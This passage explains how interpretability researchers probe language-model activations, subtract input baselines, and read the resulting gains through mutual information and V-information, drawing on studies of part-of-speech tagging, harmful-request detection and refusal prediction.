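# What probe gains over an input baseline measure about learned representations

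## What is a probe, and what is subtracted from its score?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activations of a larger neural network. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a request is harmful. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property in a form the probe can use. But the network computes its activations from the input, and the property may be predictable from the input alone. Researchers therefore often train a second model of the same kind, the input baseline, on the input or simple features of it, and subtract its score from the probe's. Many interpret the difference as a measure of what the network has computed. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on the probe, the score and the baseline, which vary from study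 to study.

### Representations and probes

A neural network works in stages called layers. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding layer then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, regardless of the tokens around it. Every later layer computes a new vector for each position from the vectors of the layer below, so the vectors gradually come to reflect context. The vector at a given layer and position is a *representation*, written R. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, each representation has 4,096 numbers.

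The probe takes R and predicts the property, or *target*, Y. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) builds a typical probe to detect harmful requests. The probe averages the representations of a prompt's last eight tokens, multiplies each number in the result by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. A high total means "unsafe". A probe that computes a weighted sum like this is called a linear probe. Other probes are small neural networks, usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which can also detect properties that no weighted sum reveals. The set of functions a probe can learn is its *predictive family*, V.

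The family matters because a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. Their accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a neural network to classify a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera learned image classification.

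### Scores and information

Researchers score a probe on *held-out* examples, which are not used in training, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples it gets right, so 180 out of 200 is 90%. Log loss also takes confidence into account. For each example, it is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the true label, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.32 bits and a probability of 0.1 gives 3.32. For numerical targets, the usual score is R² (unrelated to the representation R), the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. If the variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, R² is 0.75. Many recent papers instead report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

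Log loss has a direct link to information theory. The *entropy* of the answer Y to a yes-or-no question, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the uncertainty before one has seen any evidence. It is 1 bit if both answers are equally common and 0.81 bits if three quarters are yes. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the evidence X. If X sorts the examples into two equal halves, one where the answer is always yes and one where yes and no are equally common, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits in the first half and 1 bit in the second, or 0.5 bits on average. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the reduction in uncertainty, here 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

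No predictor that sees only R can have an expected log loss below H(Y|R), so H(Y) minus the probe's expected log loss is a lower bound on I(R;Y). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate this mutual information. Restricting the predictor to V gives a different and usually smaller quantity, called V-information or usable information.

### The gain

Write Perf(·) for the held-out score of a probe trained on whatever stands in the brackets, and B for the baseline input. The *gain* is then

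Perf(R) − Perf(B).

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this gain baselined probing performance and interpret it as an estimate of how much more accessible Y is in R than in B to probes of family V. A higher score must mean a better probe, so log loss is negated. The gain is in percentage points for accuracy and in bits for log loss. The two can disagree because a probe can assign higher probability to answers it already got right, which improves log loss but not accuracy.

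### What researchers subtract

The weakest baseline is chance, or the score from always guessing the most common label. If 73% of examples share a label, always guessing that label scores 73%. Subtracting this baseline corrects only for class imbalance, so the remaining score still credits the network for anything in the input that predicts Y.

For properties of single words, researchers often subtract the score of a probe on the embedding layer, or on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. This is meant to remove what word identity alone predicts. In part-of-speech tagging, the word alone is often enough ("the" is almost always a determiner), but a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb and needs context. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) used a simpler baseline that predicts each word's most frequent tag without using vectors.

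For properties of whole texts, the usual baseline is a classifier on word counts ("bag of words") or on n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent words or characters. Many versions use TF-IDF weighting, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. These classifiers don't use the network, and they are meant to rule out the possibility that the probe only detects keywords. Tsatsos cites a 2026 result by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and simple word-count classifiers matched them. In Tsatsos's comparison, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, a prompt set that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). On prompts from two other benchmarks, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20.

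An *untrained twin* is a network with the same architecture as the trained one but with random weights. Researchers probe it in the same way to find out how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input rather than from training. Belinkov notes that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features, so this baseline can be far above chance.

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe's own capacity to memorise, so they designed a control task that changes the labels but keeps the representation the same. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. No network can have learned this mapping beforehand, so a probe can solve the task only by recognising the word in R and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined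 *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy might come from word identity being easier to read there, rather than from a better encoding of part of speech.

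*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are poor stand-ins for language tasks, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences. Researchers still use adapted versions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state into another run of the model, would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, and the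 AUC difference averaged 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Some studies also compare the probe's score with an upper reference point, either human performance or the score of a dedicated model that sees the full input. This comparison is rarer, though it helps readers interpret the gain over the baseline. A gain of three points is 75% of the possible improvement if four points were available, but only 15% if twenty were.

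### Two examples from 2026

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether a model's hidden state just before it starts to answer reveals what kind of answer it will give. A small model that cannot answer a question may refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei fitted a linear probe at each of 29 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and took the best one, then subtracted the accuracy of the strongest of four baselines from the probe's accuracy. The baselines were a TF-IDF classifier, a classifier on numerical features of the question, one on those features plus the subject area, and one on those features plus the subject area and a label for the question's expected difficulty. Accuracies below are in per cent.

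| Target | Probe's peak | Majority guess | Strongest baseline | Margin over majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 89.4 | 73.2 | 82.0 | +16.2 | +7.4 |
| Correct answer, all questions | 82.4 | 70.0 | 80.0 | +12.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | 80.5 | 66.7 | 83.0 | +13.8 | −2.5 |
| Question about events after the training cutoff | 98.2 | 62.2 | 95.2 | +36.0 | +3.0 |

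The largest margin over the majority guess nearly disappears, because almost every question about recent events names a year. The correctness gains are within the spread between test folds. Only the gain for refusals is much larger than the spread, at about four times its size. On the same refusal target, the gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points, again within the spread, for Llama 3.2 3B.

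The gain depends partly on which baselines are included. For correctness over all questions, the strongest baseline includes the difficulty label, which a person supplied, and the probe gains 2.4 points over it. The same probe would have gained 5.7 points over the TF-IDF classifier alone (76.7%). The probe's score is also the best of 29, while the baseline's is the best of four. Kazei warns that the expected gain is therefore slightly positive even without any signal, and that margins within a couple of points of zero carry this bias.

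Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, changed the test questions instead. They trained probes on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change anything in the world, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes scored 92.50% to 94.78%, compared with 83.26% for a bag-of-words classifier, 85.98% for an n-gram classifier, and 84.13% for a classifier on sentence embeddings from E5, a separate trained encoder.

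The probes were then tested on 220 new requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a look at live inventory, but the number needed to answer it is already in the request. Here the probes scored 58.18% to 62.27%, against 38.64% for bag of words, 35.91% for n-grams and 37.27% for E5. The probes' own scores fell by 30 to 34 points, but the baselines' scores fell further, so the gain over the strongest baseline rose from between 6.5 and 8.8 points to between 19.5 and 23.6. This is decent evidence that the probes use information these three classifiers miss. It also means that the size of a gain depends on the test set as much as on the network, and that a gain is hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it.

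### Five claims

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probe scores to show the quality of a representation, the readability or extractability of the information in it, or even how the model does its task, often without defining these terms. The 2019 blog post describes a similar substitution. Researchers start from the broad hypothesis that a network developed a notion of Y in order to do its job better, cannot test that directly, and test instead whether a given kind of probe predicts Y from R better than from a baseline. Five different claims are in play here, and each asserts more about the network than the one before:

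1. The property can be decoded: a probe from family V, trained on R, predicts Y on held-out examples better than guessing does.
2. The network made the property easier to decode: probes from V predict Y better from R than from B, where B is the input or stated simple features of it.
3. Training caused this: the advantage comes from what the network learned, and an untrained twin would not show it to the same degree.
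4. The model uses the property: its output depends causally on the property as R encodes it.
5. The model spends computation on the property: it devotes parameters, layers or training effort to producing the feature.

These claims are ordered by ambition, and a more ambitious claim does not always imply the less ambitious ones. For instance, a model could use a property that no linear probe can read. A model may also rely heavily on a property that takes very little computation to obtain, such as whether a certain word occurs in the prompt, which the embedding layer already supplies.

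Subtracting a text classifier's score from a probe's score helps show whether information is easier to decode from the model's activations than from the text. It cannot show that training was responsible, since a probe on an untrained model with the same architecture might also beat the classifier. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probing as a way to establish that information is present. They list "the model uses P" among the conclusions it cannot support, because activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Choo and colleagues say that they did not test whether their models use the information their probes found. Kazei treats use as a separate question and investigates it by intervening on the hidden state.

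## Does a gain measure information or ease of reading?

When a probe beats its input baseline, it is tempting to conclude that the network has added information about Y. In the sense of mutual information, no network can do this. By the *data processing inequality*, every function f satisfies

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so f(X) can't allow a better prediction of Y than X does, provided that computation is unlimited. A frozen network is such a function, because the same input always produces the same R. If the input leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, every layer of every network leaves at least 0.5 bits. R² has a similar ceiling, the share of Y's variance that an ideal predictor with the full input could account for. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends judging probe scores against this ceiling. In one of Garg's simulations, a probe's R² of 0.64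 was better than it sounds, because the ceiling was 0.82.

A positive gain over a baseline that sees the full input therefore can't be a gain in mutual information. Either it is estimation error, or R holds the information in a form that suits the probe better. If B contains only part of the input, such as a word without its sentence, R can carry more information about Y than B does, but the network has only passed on that extra information from the rest of the sentence.

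### What a perfect probe would measure

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* took this argument to its conclusion. The paper treats probing as the estimation of I(Y;R). Its baseline is a *control function* c(R), a function of the representation that discards whatever the baseline should not have. In the experiments, c maps the vector for a word in context back to the word itself, then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The paper defines the gain as

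G = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R).

Since c(R) is a function of R, G is never negative, by the data processing inequality. G also equals I(Y; R | c(R)), the information about Y that R adds beyond c(R). In this idealised setting, a probe on R alone and a probe on R and the baseline together give the same result, which is not true of real probes.

The paper's main theorem concerns the language model BERT. Let S be a sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes for it. Since BERT(S) is a function of S, I(Y;BERT(S)) ≤ I(Y;S). Now assume that no two sentences receive the same vectors. Then one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so S is also a function of BERT(S), and I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;BERT(S)). The two quantities must be equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

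The same reasoning applies to the vector of a single word in context, if that vector is unique to its sentence and position. Write W for the word. If the baseline identifies the word and nothing more, the gain becomes

G = I(Y;S) − I(Y;W) = I(Y;S|W).

BERT no longer appears in the formula, which now measures how much a sentence reveals about, say, the part of speech of "love" beyond what the word alone reveals. This is a fact about English, so the paper concludes that perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about the representation.

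### Eleven languages

Real probes are imperfect, and the paper's experiments show how much this matters. The researchers probed multilingual BERT for part of speech in eleven languages. For each language and type of input, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest log loss on validation data. One baseline was fastText, a set of static word vectors trained separately for each language. The other was a one-hot code, which identifies each word by its position in a list, so the probe has to learn a vector for every word from scratch. They repeated the experiment with dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another, such as subject or object. The losses and gains below are in bits, and the differences were calculated from unrounded losses.

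| Language | Training words | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot | Gain over fastText, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
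| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In English, the part-of-speech gain over fastText is 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag. The gain is negative in six of the eleven languages, although G can't be negative.

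The negative numbers come from estimation error. A probe's expected log loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of bits the probe loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. Subtracting the BERT probe's loss from the baseline's gives

measured gain = G + KL(baseline probe) − KL(BERT probe).

If the BERT probe's penalty (its distance from its ideal) is larger than the baseline probe's, the measured gain is lower than the true gain, G. In Turkish the measured gain is −0.13 bits and G is at least zero, so the BERT probe's penalty must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the baseline's. A shortage of training data can't fully explain this, since the measured gain is negative in Finnish, which has 162,584 training words, and positive in Marathi, which has 2,997.

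The two baselines give an idea of how large the estimation errors are. FastText and the one-hot code both give each word its own vector, so they contain the same information about Y, but their losses in English are 0.39 and 0.64 bits. The 0.25-bit difference is entirely estimation error, and it is larger than the 0.16 bits that BERT gained over fastText. These part-of-speech gains are therefore very weak evidence about Shannon information.

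### Do transformers keep the whole input?

The theorem assumes that the map from sentences to representations is *injective*, meaning that different sentences never share a representation. In 2020 the argument for this was informal. It held that a coincidence is extremely unlikely because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, different prompts almost surely get different last-token vectors. In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

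The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts, as a function of the network's weights. With standard components, this function is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. So if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the two prompts get the same vector with probability zero. Gradient descent can't concentrate probability on a set without volume, so the result also holds after any finite number of training steps.

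Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, both above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt token by token from the hidden states at all positions of a layer reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

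The theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, which is its most important feature for probing. Wherever it applies, I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) for both the trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture. The information is therefore preserved with or without training, and the true Shannon gain over a fixed baseline is the same for every such model. Nikolaou and colleagues note that missing information can't explain a probe's failure. Likewise, a probe's success doesn't show that the network preserved something another network would have lost.

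Some of the proof's limits affect common probing set-ups. It doesn't cover BERT, in which each token's vector also depends on the words after it. In a decoder-only model, the vector of an earlier token contains nothing about later ones, so a probe on "love" in "love is blind" can't use "is blind". The proof also doesn't cover *pooling*, in which researchers average several vectors before probing them, because different sets of vectors can have the same average. Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests averages eight tokens, and the eleven-language experiment averaged the pieces of each word. A similar proof might work for averages.

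The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theory to each layer separately and tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on large samples of prompts. The tests found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a small number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the hidden states. Von Strauss adds that the proof does not cover clipping or low-precision training updates, both of which are common in practice.

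These exceptions matter less than the gap between telling two vectors apart and learning something from how they differ. An ideal reader could recover both prompts from vectors only 0.001 apart, because the vectors are still distinct, but a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples can't.

### Information for a limited reader

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* acknowledges that many researchers really want to know how easy the information is to extract. It identifies only one work that might count as an attempt to define this formally, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020). Their theory replaces the ideal reader with a limited one.

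The limits come from the predictive family V. Each function f in V takes either an observation x or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The probability it gives to y given x is written f[x](y). Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the observation, a condition they call *optional ignorance*. If some function in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a function that outputs P for every input, including the blank. A linear probe with a constant term meets this condition because setting all its weights to zero leaves only the constant.

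*V-entropy* is the lowest expected log loss that the family can achieve, with or without the observation:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)], over all f in V

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](Y)], over all f in V

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the functions in V reach or approach. *V-information* is the reduction in V-entropy:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. Enlarging the family can lower a V-entropy but never raise it. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The arrow marks direction, which matters because X may be easy to use for predicting Y when Y is nearly useless for predicting X.

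V-information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so processing an input can increase it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label Y, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about Y and the decrypted text has a lot. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a formal version. In its example, a one-way permutation, which is a reversible function that no efficient algorithm can reverse, scrambles a random n-bit string X. The scrambled string still carries all n bits of information about X. The task is to determine whether the sum of a randomly chosen set of X's bits is odd or even. This is easy to compute from X, but an efficient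 algorithm that sees only the scrambled string can do at most negligibly better than chance. This assumes that one-way permutations exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a broader case for the same view. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of a game and playing against itself, without any human games. Shannon's theory implies that it gained almost no information. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a useful measure of information must account for the observer's computing power.

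R² is a special case of V-information. Let V contain the linear functions that predict a normal distribution for Y with a fixed variance of ½. The negative natural logarithm of that distribution's density is (y − prediction)² plus a constant, so minimising log loss also minimises squared error. For a single numerical target, the V-information is then the variance of Y minus the smallest mean squared error, which equals R² times the variance. A gain in R² from linear regression is therefore a gain in V-information divided by the variance of Y.

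V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Suppose that every log probability lies between −C and C and that there are N independent examples. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from the sample differs from the true V-information by at most

4 · Rad(V, N) + 2C · √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

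Rad(V, N) is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the family can fit random noise in N examples. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is loose. In the English experiment, where N = 203,762, the second term alone is 0.08 bits, half of the gain, if the smallest allowed probability is about 0.7% (C = 5) and δ = 0.05. With Marathi's 2,997 words it is 0.64 bits, more than four times the gain there. Actual errors are usually much smaller than worst-case bounds, but interpreting small gains on small datasets still requires repeated runs or confidence intervals.

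### The gain as a difference in usable information

The gain from the first section now has an exact meaning, if the score is log loss and each probe is the best in its family. Negated log loss makes the gain H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R). Adding and subtracting H_V(Y) gives

[H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)] − [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B)] = I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y).

The term H_V(Y) cancels only if both probes make equally good predictions without any input. Classifiers with a constant term for each class meet this condition because they can match any set of class frequencies.

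In the English experiment, BERT's vectors gave the probes 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of usable information about part of speech, and fastText's gave them 3.22. Interpreted as V-information, the difference of 0.16 bits means that these probes can extract that much more from BERT's vectors than from fastText's. It therefore describes BERT, whereas as an estimate of Shannon information it was a noisy measurement of English. This interpretation also makes sense of negative gains, since a gain of −0.13 bits in Turkish can mean that fastText's vectors suit these probes better than BERT's. Part of the deficit may still come from training, because V-entropy is defined by the best probe in the family, and the probe that researchers trained may not be the best one.

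Gains over the full input can now be positive too, since a network can rearrange the input so that a limited probe does better on R than on X. The second of the five claims in the previous section, that the network made the property easier to decode, is about this kind of gain. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-information to compare layers, tracking how usable the information from the context is at each layer of several language models.

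In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) explain the same facts using ordinary mutual information. They treat each probe's score as a lower bound on it, which may be far below the true value. They probed a 24-layer speech model for the identity of spoken words, and linear probes did best in the middle layers. When they fine-tuned all the layers above the one under study, which amounts to using a much stronger probe, the estimates rose at every layer and the early layers no longer lagged in the same way. They conclude that the middle layers made the information more accessible to a linear probe rather than restoring lost information. V-information measures this accessibility directly. The two accounts differ mostly in vocabulary, as long as the rise towards the middle layers isn't described as an increase in mutual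 information.

### What else changes the number

A gain in V-information depends on the network and on several choices that researchers make, most importantly the probe family V. As V grows towards the set of all functions, the gain approaches the true Shannon difference, which is zero or less if B is the full input. A stronger family can therefore reduce a gain or remove it. For example, in part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, the older language model from the previous section, a linear probe did better on the second layer than on the context-free word vectors, but an MLP probe did not. The network, the baseline and the target were the same in both comparisons.

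Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, look for a principled way to choose a family of probes. They show that, under mild conditions, if two language models always produce the same output scores, their final-layer representations can differ only by an affine map (a combination of rotating, stretching and shifting). A claim about what a representation contains shouldn't depend on such a change of coordinates, so the family should give the same results before and after it. Lee and Kondor also want the probe to be shallow, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes being the case of degree 1.

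This is a good argument for linear probes over many ad hoc alternatives, but it doesn't determine the probe's degree. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor's simplest degree-2 probes beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUC across several sizes of the Pythia models, a difference as large as many published gains over a baseline. Common training methods also break the symmetry. Most researchers penalise large weights when they train a linear probe, and rescaling the representation changes the penalty's effect.

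Even when both probes are linear, they rarely have the same capacity, because B and R have different numbers of dimensions. To choose among 16 tags, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 numbers has 65,552 parameters. On a static word vector of 300 numbers it has 4,816, and on a bag of words with a vocabulary of 20,000 it has 320,016. If there are at least as many dimensions as training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on those examples. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) leaves to future work the related question of how quickly a trained encoder's advantage over a random one disappears as the number of features grows. Until there is an answer, it is sensible to reduce B and R to the same number of dimensions, or to report how the gain changes with dimension.

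The one-hot code shows that the effect of dimension also depends on the amount of data. A linear probe on one-hot vectors is a lookup table with separate tag probabilities for each word. Given unlimited data, no predictor that sees only the word can beat it, so the one-hot code's V-information is at least as high as that of any static word vector. In the eleven-language experiment, which used MLP probes and limited data, the one-hot code did worse than fastText in every language. A probe on one-hot vectors can't apply what it learns about one word to another, whereas fastText makes this possible by giving related words similar vectors.

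The derivation also requires log loss, or squared error for numerical targets, but many studies report accuracy. Choi and colleagues proved bounds that show how loosely accuracy constrains information. With two equally common classes, a probe that is right 90% of the time and never gives the true class a probability below 1% can produce an estimate of the mutual information anywhere between −0.56 and 0.90 bits. The estimate is lowest when the probe gives the true class a probability just over 50% when it is right and 1% when it is wrong. Choi and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice and describe accuracy as a good surrogate.

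In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and computed the gain over random word vectors in both accuracy and log loss. The rank correlation between the two gains was 0.18 in English and 0.13 in French and Spanish. These correlations are close to zero, though Zhu and Rudzicz treat them as a strong benchmark for other comparisons. The correlations come from varying the settings of one type of probe, and many settings may perform almost identically, so they don't show that accuracy and log loss would rank different representations differently. Still, a gain in accuracy may not translate into a gain in bits.

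### How strong should the probe be?

Because the choice of probe family matters so much, researchers have argued about how large the family should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the strongest probe available, because it gives the tightest lower bound on the mutual information I(Y;R). The paper rejects the worry that a strong probe might "learn the task" by itself, arguing that learning to predict Y from R is no different, in terms of information, from finding that R encodes Y. It also questions whether memorisation is a fault, since people memorise a lot when they learn a language.

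Zhu and Rudzicz reply that the difference is real. They write a probe's log loss as

H(Y) − I(Y;R) + KL,

where KL is again the penalty for the probe's distance from the true probabilities. A low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes KL small. Injectivity strengthens their point. If every layer preserves the input, I(Y;R) is the same at every layer, and all differences in loss between layers come from the KL term. Anyone who compares layers is then comparing how hard they make the probe's job, which is exactly what the strongest possible probe would hide.

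Hewitt and Liang showed that restricting a probe can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. When they cut their MLP probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, its selectivity on part-of-speech tagging rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Greater selectivity came with a larger loss of accuracy on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while an MLP reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, which means the MLP predicted randomly assigned behaviour slightly better than real grammar.

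Favoring simple probes can also mislead. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank and size of their weight matrices. When they allowed only the simplest probes, one-hot codes and random word vectors almost always beat BERT, because word identity is the best single clue in these tasks and a one-hot code makes it trivial to read. They call this result nonsensical, but they also argue that choosing the most accurate probe turns probing into ordinary work on tagging and parsing, and reveals nothing about the representation. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the whole curves. They also recommend harder targets, such as the full grammatical tree of a sentence, where BERT-like models had a much clearer lead over static vectors.

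The strongest probe is the right choice for testing whether R contains any information about Y, though for last-token vectors in decoder-only models, the injectivity theorem largely settles that question without a probe. Claims about what the network has made accessible require a limited family of probes and a reason for the limit. One reason might be the way the rest of the network uses R. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* itself grants that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that later components can exploit. Transformer layers begin by applying linear maps to a normalised version of R, which supports using linear probes. But training does not require a network to make the properties that interest researchers linearly separable, so a linear probe can miss a property that later layers extract in several steps.

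One can also question whether B and R should be probed with the same family. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) argues that each representation should be paired with the probe that suits it best. It scores each pair by its Bayesian evidence, the probability the probe assigns to the observed labels, averaged over its possible parameters. This score automatically penalises probes that are more flexible than the data justify, and the results suggest that even a linear probe is too flexible for some tasks.

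Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the reader's data instead of the reader's functions. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is the amount by which R then reduces the reader's expected log loss on new examples:

I(R→Y | d_N) = H(Y | d_N) − H(Y | R, d_N).

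Both terms are expected losses under the true distribution when the reader predicts from its current beliefs. The quantity doesn't obey the data processing inequality, and it can be negative if R worsens the predictions of a reader that has seen too few examples. As the number of examples N grows, the quantity approaches V-information, which equals mutual information if the reader's model family contains the true distribution. Plotting it against N therefore shows how quickly a reader can learn to use R, which is closely related to codelength.

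Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for part of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with datasets from a single example up to the full training set. With very few English examples, probes on vectors from BERT and similar models predicted dependency labels less well than the label frequencies alone, because they overfitted the vectors' many dimensions. FastText's vectors already helped with that little data. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, did best. Random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText on part of speech as the data grew, which is expected because both identify the word. The ranking of representations, and so the sign of a gain, can therefore depend on how many labelled examples the researcher has.

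## What does subtracting a baseline hide?

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it doesn't show how much the information in the representation overlaps with the information in the baseline, or how large the gain could have been. It also depends on how much of the input the baseline included and how well the baseline's probe could use it. Conditional probing measures what the representation adds to the baseline, and a scale with a floor and a ceiling shows how large the gain is relative to what was possible. Repeating the comparison with increasingly rich baselines shows how much the gain depends on the choice of baseline.

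### Overlap between the representation and the baseline

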